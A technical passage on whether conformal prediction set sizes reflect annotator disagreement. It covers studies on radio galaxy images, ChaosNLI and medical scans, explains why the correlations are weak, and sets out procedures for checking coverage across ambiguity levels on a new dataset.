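Walls and colleagues used Monte Carlo calibration, which Hagos and Lundström did not test, in their study of 1,256 radio galaxy images. The images had about 4.7 labels each, and the calibration used 100 draws per calibration image. They had trained their classifier on majority labels. At a coverage level of 87%, set size had a correlation of 0.30 with the entropy of the astronomers' labels and 0.15 with the predictive entropy of a Bayesian neural network, which averages forecasts over many plausible settings of the network's weights.

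Walls and colleagues infer that the two measures capture different kinds of uncertainty, and that the coverage guarantee makes set size reflect the ambiguity of the labels. The contested comments above show that the guarantee doesn't imply this, and a correlation of 0.30 is weak support for it. With about 157 test images, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.15 to 0.44 for that correlation and −0.01 to 0.30 for the other, so the difference between them may also be due to chance.

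The coverage level strongly affected set size. Nearly every set contained one class at 84%, but at 85% many contained two or three, and some had jumped directly from one to three. Walls and colleagues attribute the jump to the astronomers' habit of choosing the second galaxy type when an image was unclear, which gave the ambiguous images almost identical scores.

They conclude that soft labels are hard to collect, which severely limits the method for specialised tasks like this one. They invited 14 astronomers to label images. Eight supplied 4,641 labels, and only two labelled every image. More labels per image would help, but astronomers want automatic classifiers because they can't label so many images by hand.

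### Why the correlations are weak

Model error is the most general explanation. A network trained on few similar images may spread its forecast over several labels and produce a large set, even if people agree on the label. In the study by Hagos and Lundström, VGG-19 was 84% accurate on the aerial photographs and its threshold-rule sets averaged 2.1 labels, while DenseNet161 was 95% accurate and averaged 1.03. The images and human labels were the same for both, so the extra labels in VGG-19's sets came from the network.

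Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, explain why calibration can't remove this effect. They analyse regression, where each calibration error is the sum of outcome noise and model error. The threshold depends only on the distribution of these sums, so it can't show which part caused a particular error. Hagos and Lundström argue from their networks' median ECE of 0.024 that model error played a small role. But a network with a low ECE can still make large errors on individual inputs, as the constant forecast of 0.6 showed earlier.

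Model error can also make sets too small. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) compared set sizes with the 100 votes per sentence pair in ChaosNLI. The correlation between set size and vote entropy was 0.25 to 0.38 on the SNLI pairs and −0.02 to 0.18 on the MNLI pairs. The models failed more often on pairs that annotators disagreed on, and set size often didn't distinguish pairs the models learned easily from pairs they got wrong with confidence. In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) found that miss rates depend on the classifier's confidence and on how far it is from the best possible classifier. Their method aims to improve coverage where the classifier is confident and wrong.

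Having few classes also matters, because with three labels a nonempty set can have only three sizes. Chau and colleagues found that measures combining several error rates often recover information that a single set size loses, such as which predictions to trust. But the small number of possible sizes can't be the whole explanation. Mickus and colleagues averaged set sizes over about 25 classifiers at a time, which gives a much finer scale. Walls and colleagues also tried a continuous measure, the coverage level at which a second class enters the set, and its correlation with the astronomers' entropy was slightly lower, at 0.26.

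A small number of annotators hides part of any real relationship. In Kohli's data, the entropy of three votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100. If the galaxy labels are about as noisy, the correlation of 0.30 could correspond to one of 0.6 or more with the full label distributions. This explanation doesn't work for ChaosNLI, or for CIFAR-10H with its fifty votes per image. (ChaosNLI has a different problem, since most of its pairs were chosen for disagreement, and a narrow range of ambiguity lowers correlations.)

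Calibrating on voted labels gives too high a threshold and therefore too few large sets. But at any given threshold, the forecasts determine which inputs get the larger sets, so calibrating on sampled labels doesn't help if the forecasts don't distinguish contested inputs from clear ones. Whether they do depends more on the training labels. When Mickus and colleagues trained classifiers on the vote fractions of short texts, each labelled for sentiment by five people, the correlation between set size and vote entropy at α = 0.05 rose from 0.14 to 0.19 for the larger models and from 0.11 to 0.12 for the smaller ones. The gains may be small partly because five votes give noisy targets. When Kohli trained on up to 100 votes per pair, forecast entropy tracked vote entropy much more closely. Training on vote fractions and ranking inputs by forecast entropy, rather than set size, is therefore a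 better way to find contested inputs.

### Checks on a new dataset

The most direct check is to measure coverage at different levels of ambiguity. It needs several annotations for each test input:

1. Calculate the entropy of each test input's votes and sort the inputs into, say, three groups.
2. For each input, calculate the share of annotators whose label is in the prediction set.
3. Compare the average share and the average set size across the groups.

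If prediction sets grow with entropy while coverage stays near the target, set size is a usable guide to ambiguity on that data. If coverage falls as entropy rises, the sets are too small for high-entropy inputs.

The votes used for grouping should be separate from the votes used for measuring coverage. Suppose every comment has the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), every prediction set is {civil} and each comment has three votes. True coverage is 60% on every comment. Using the same votes for both steps would give a measured coverage of 89% on comments with unanimous votes, 54% on those with a 2–1 split and 33% on those with three different answers. Splitting each input's annotators into two halves, one for grouping and one for measuring coverage, avoids this error. The groups also need to be large enough, because a coverage of 90% measured on 50 inputs with one label each has a standard error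 of about four percentage points.

A project with one label per test input can at least check coverage separately for each set size. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports two methods that had 93% coverage overall on scans of organs but produced only ten sets with more than one label among 17,778. Coverage on those sets was 60% for one method and 40% for the other. Ten sets are too few to estimate coverage well, and with so few larger sets, set size could hardly distinguish difficult scans from easy ones. This check can also miss poor coverage on ambiguous inputs. When 16% of the platform's comments are contested, every set has one label and the only size group has 92% coverage, although the sets omit the label that half the readers of the contested comments would choose.

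*Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating separately for each group of inputs can equalise coverage between groups while leaving large gaps in coverage within them. One group can also have smaller sets overall because it contains more easy inputs, even if its sets are larger than the other group's on inputs of the same kind. A platform that compares set sizes for two languages should therefore compare comments with similar levels of disagreement.

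A useful check is to recompute the sets with a second classifier and at several error rates. If the list of inputs with the largest sets changes substantially, set size depends more on the model or the chosen error rate than on how people read the inputs.
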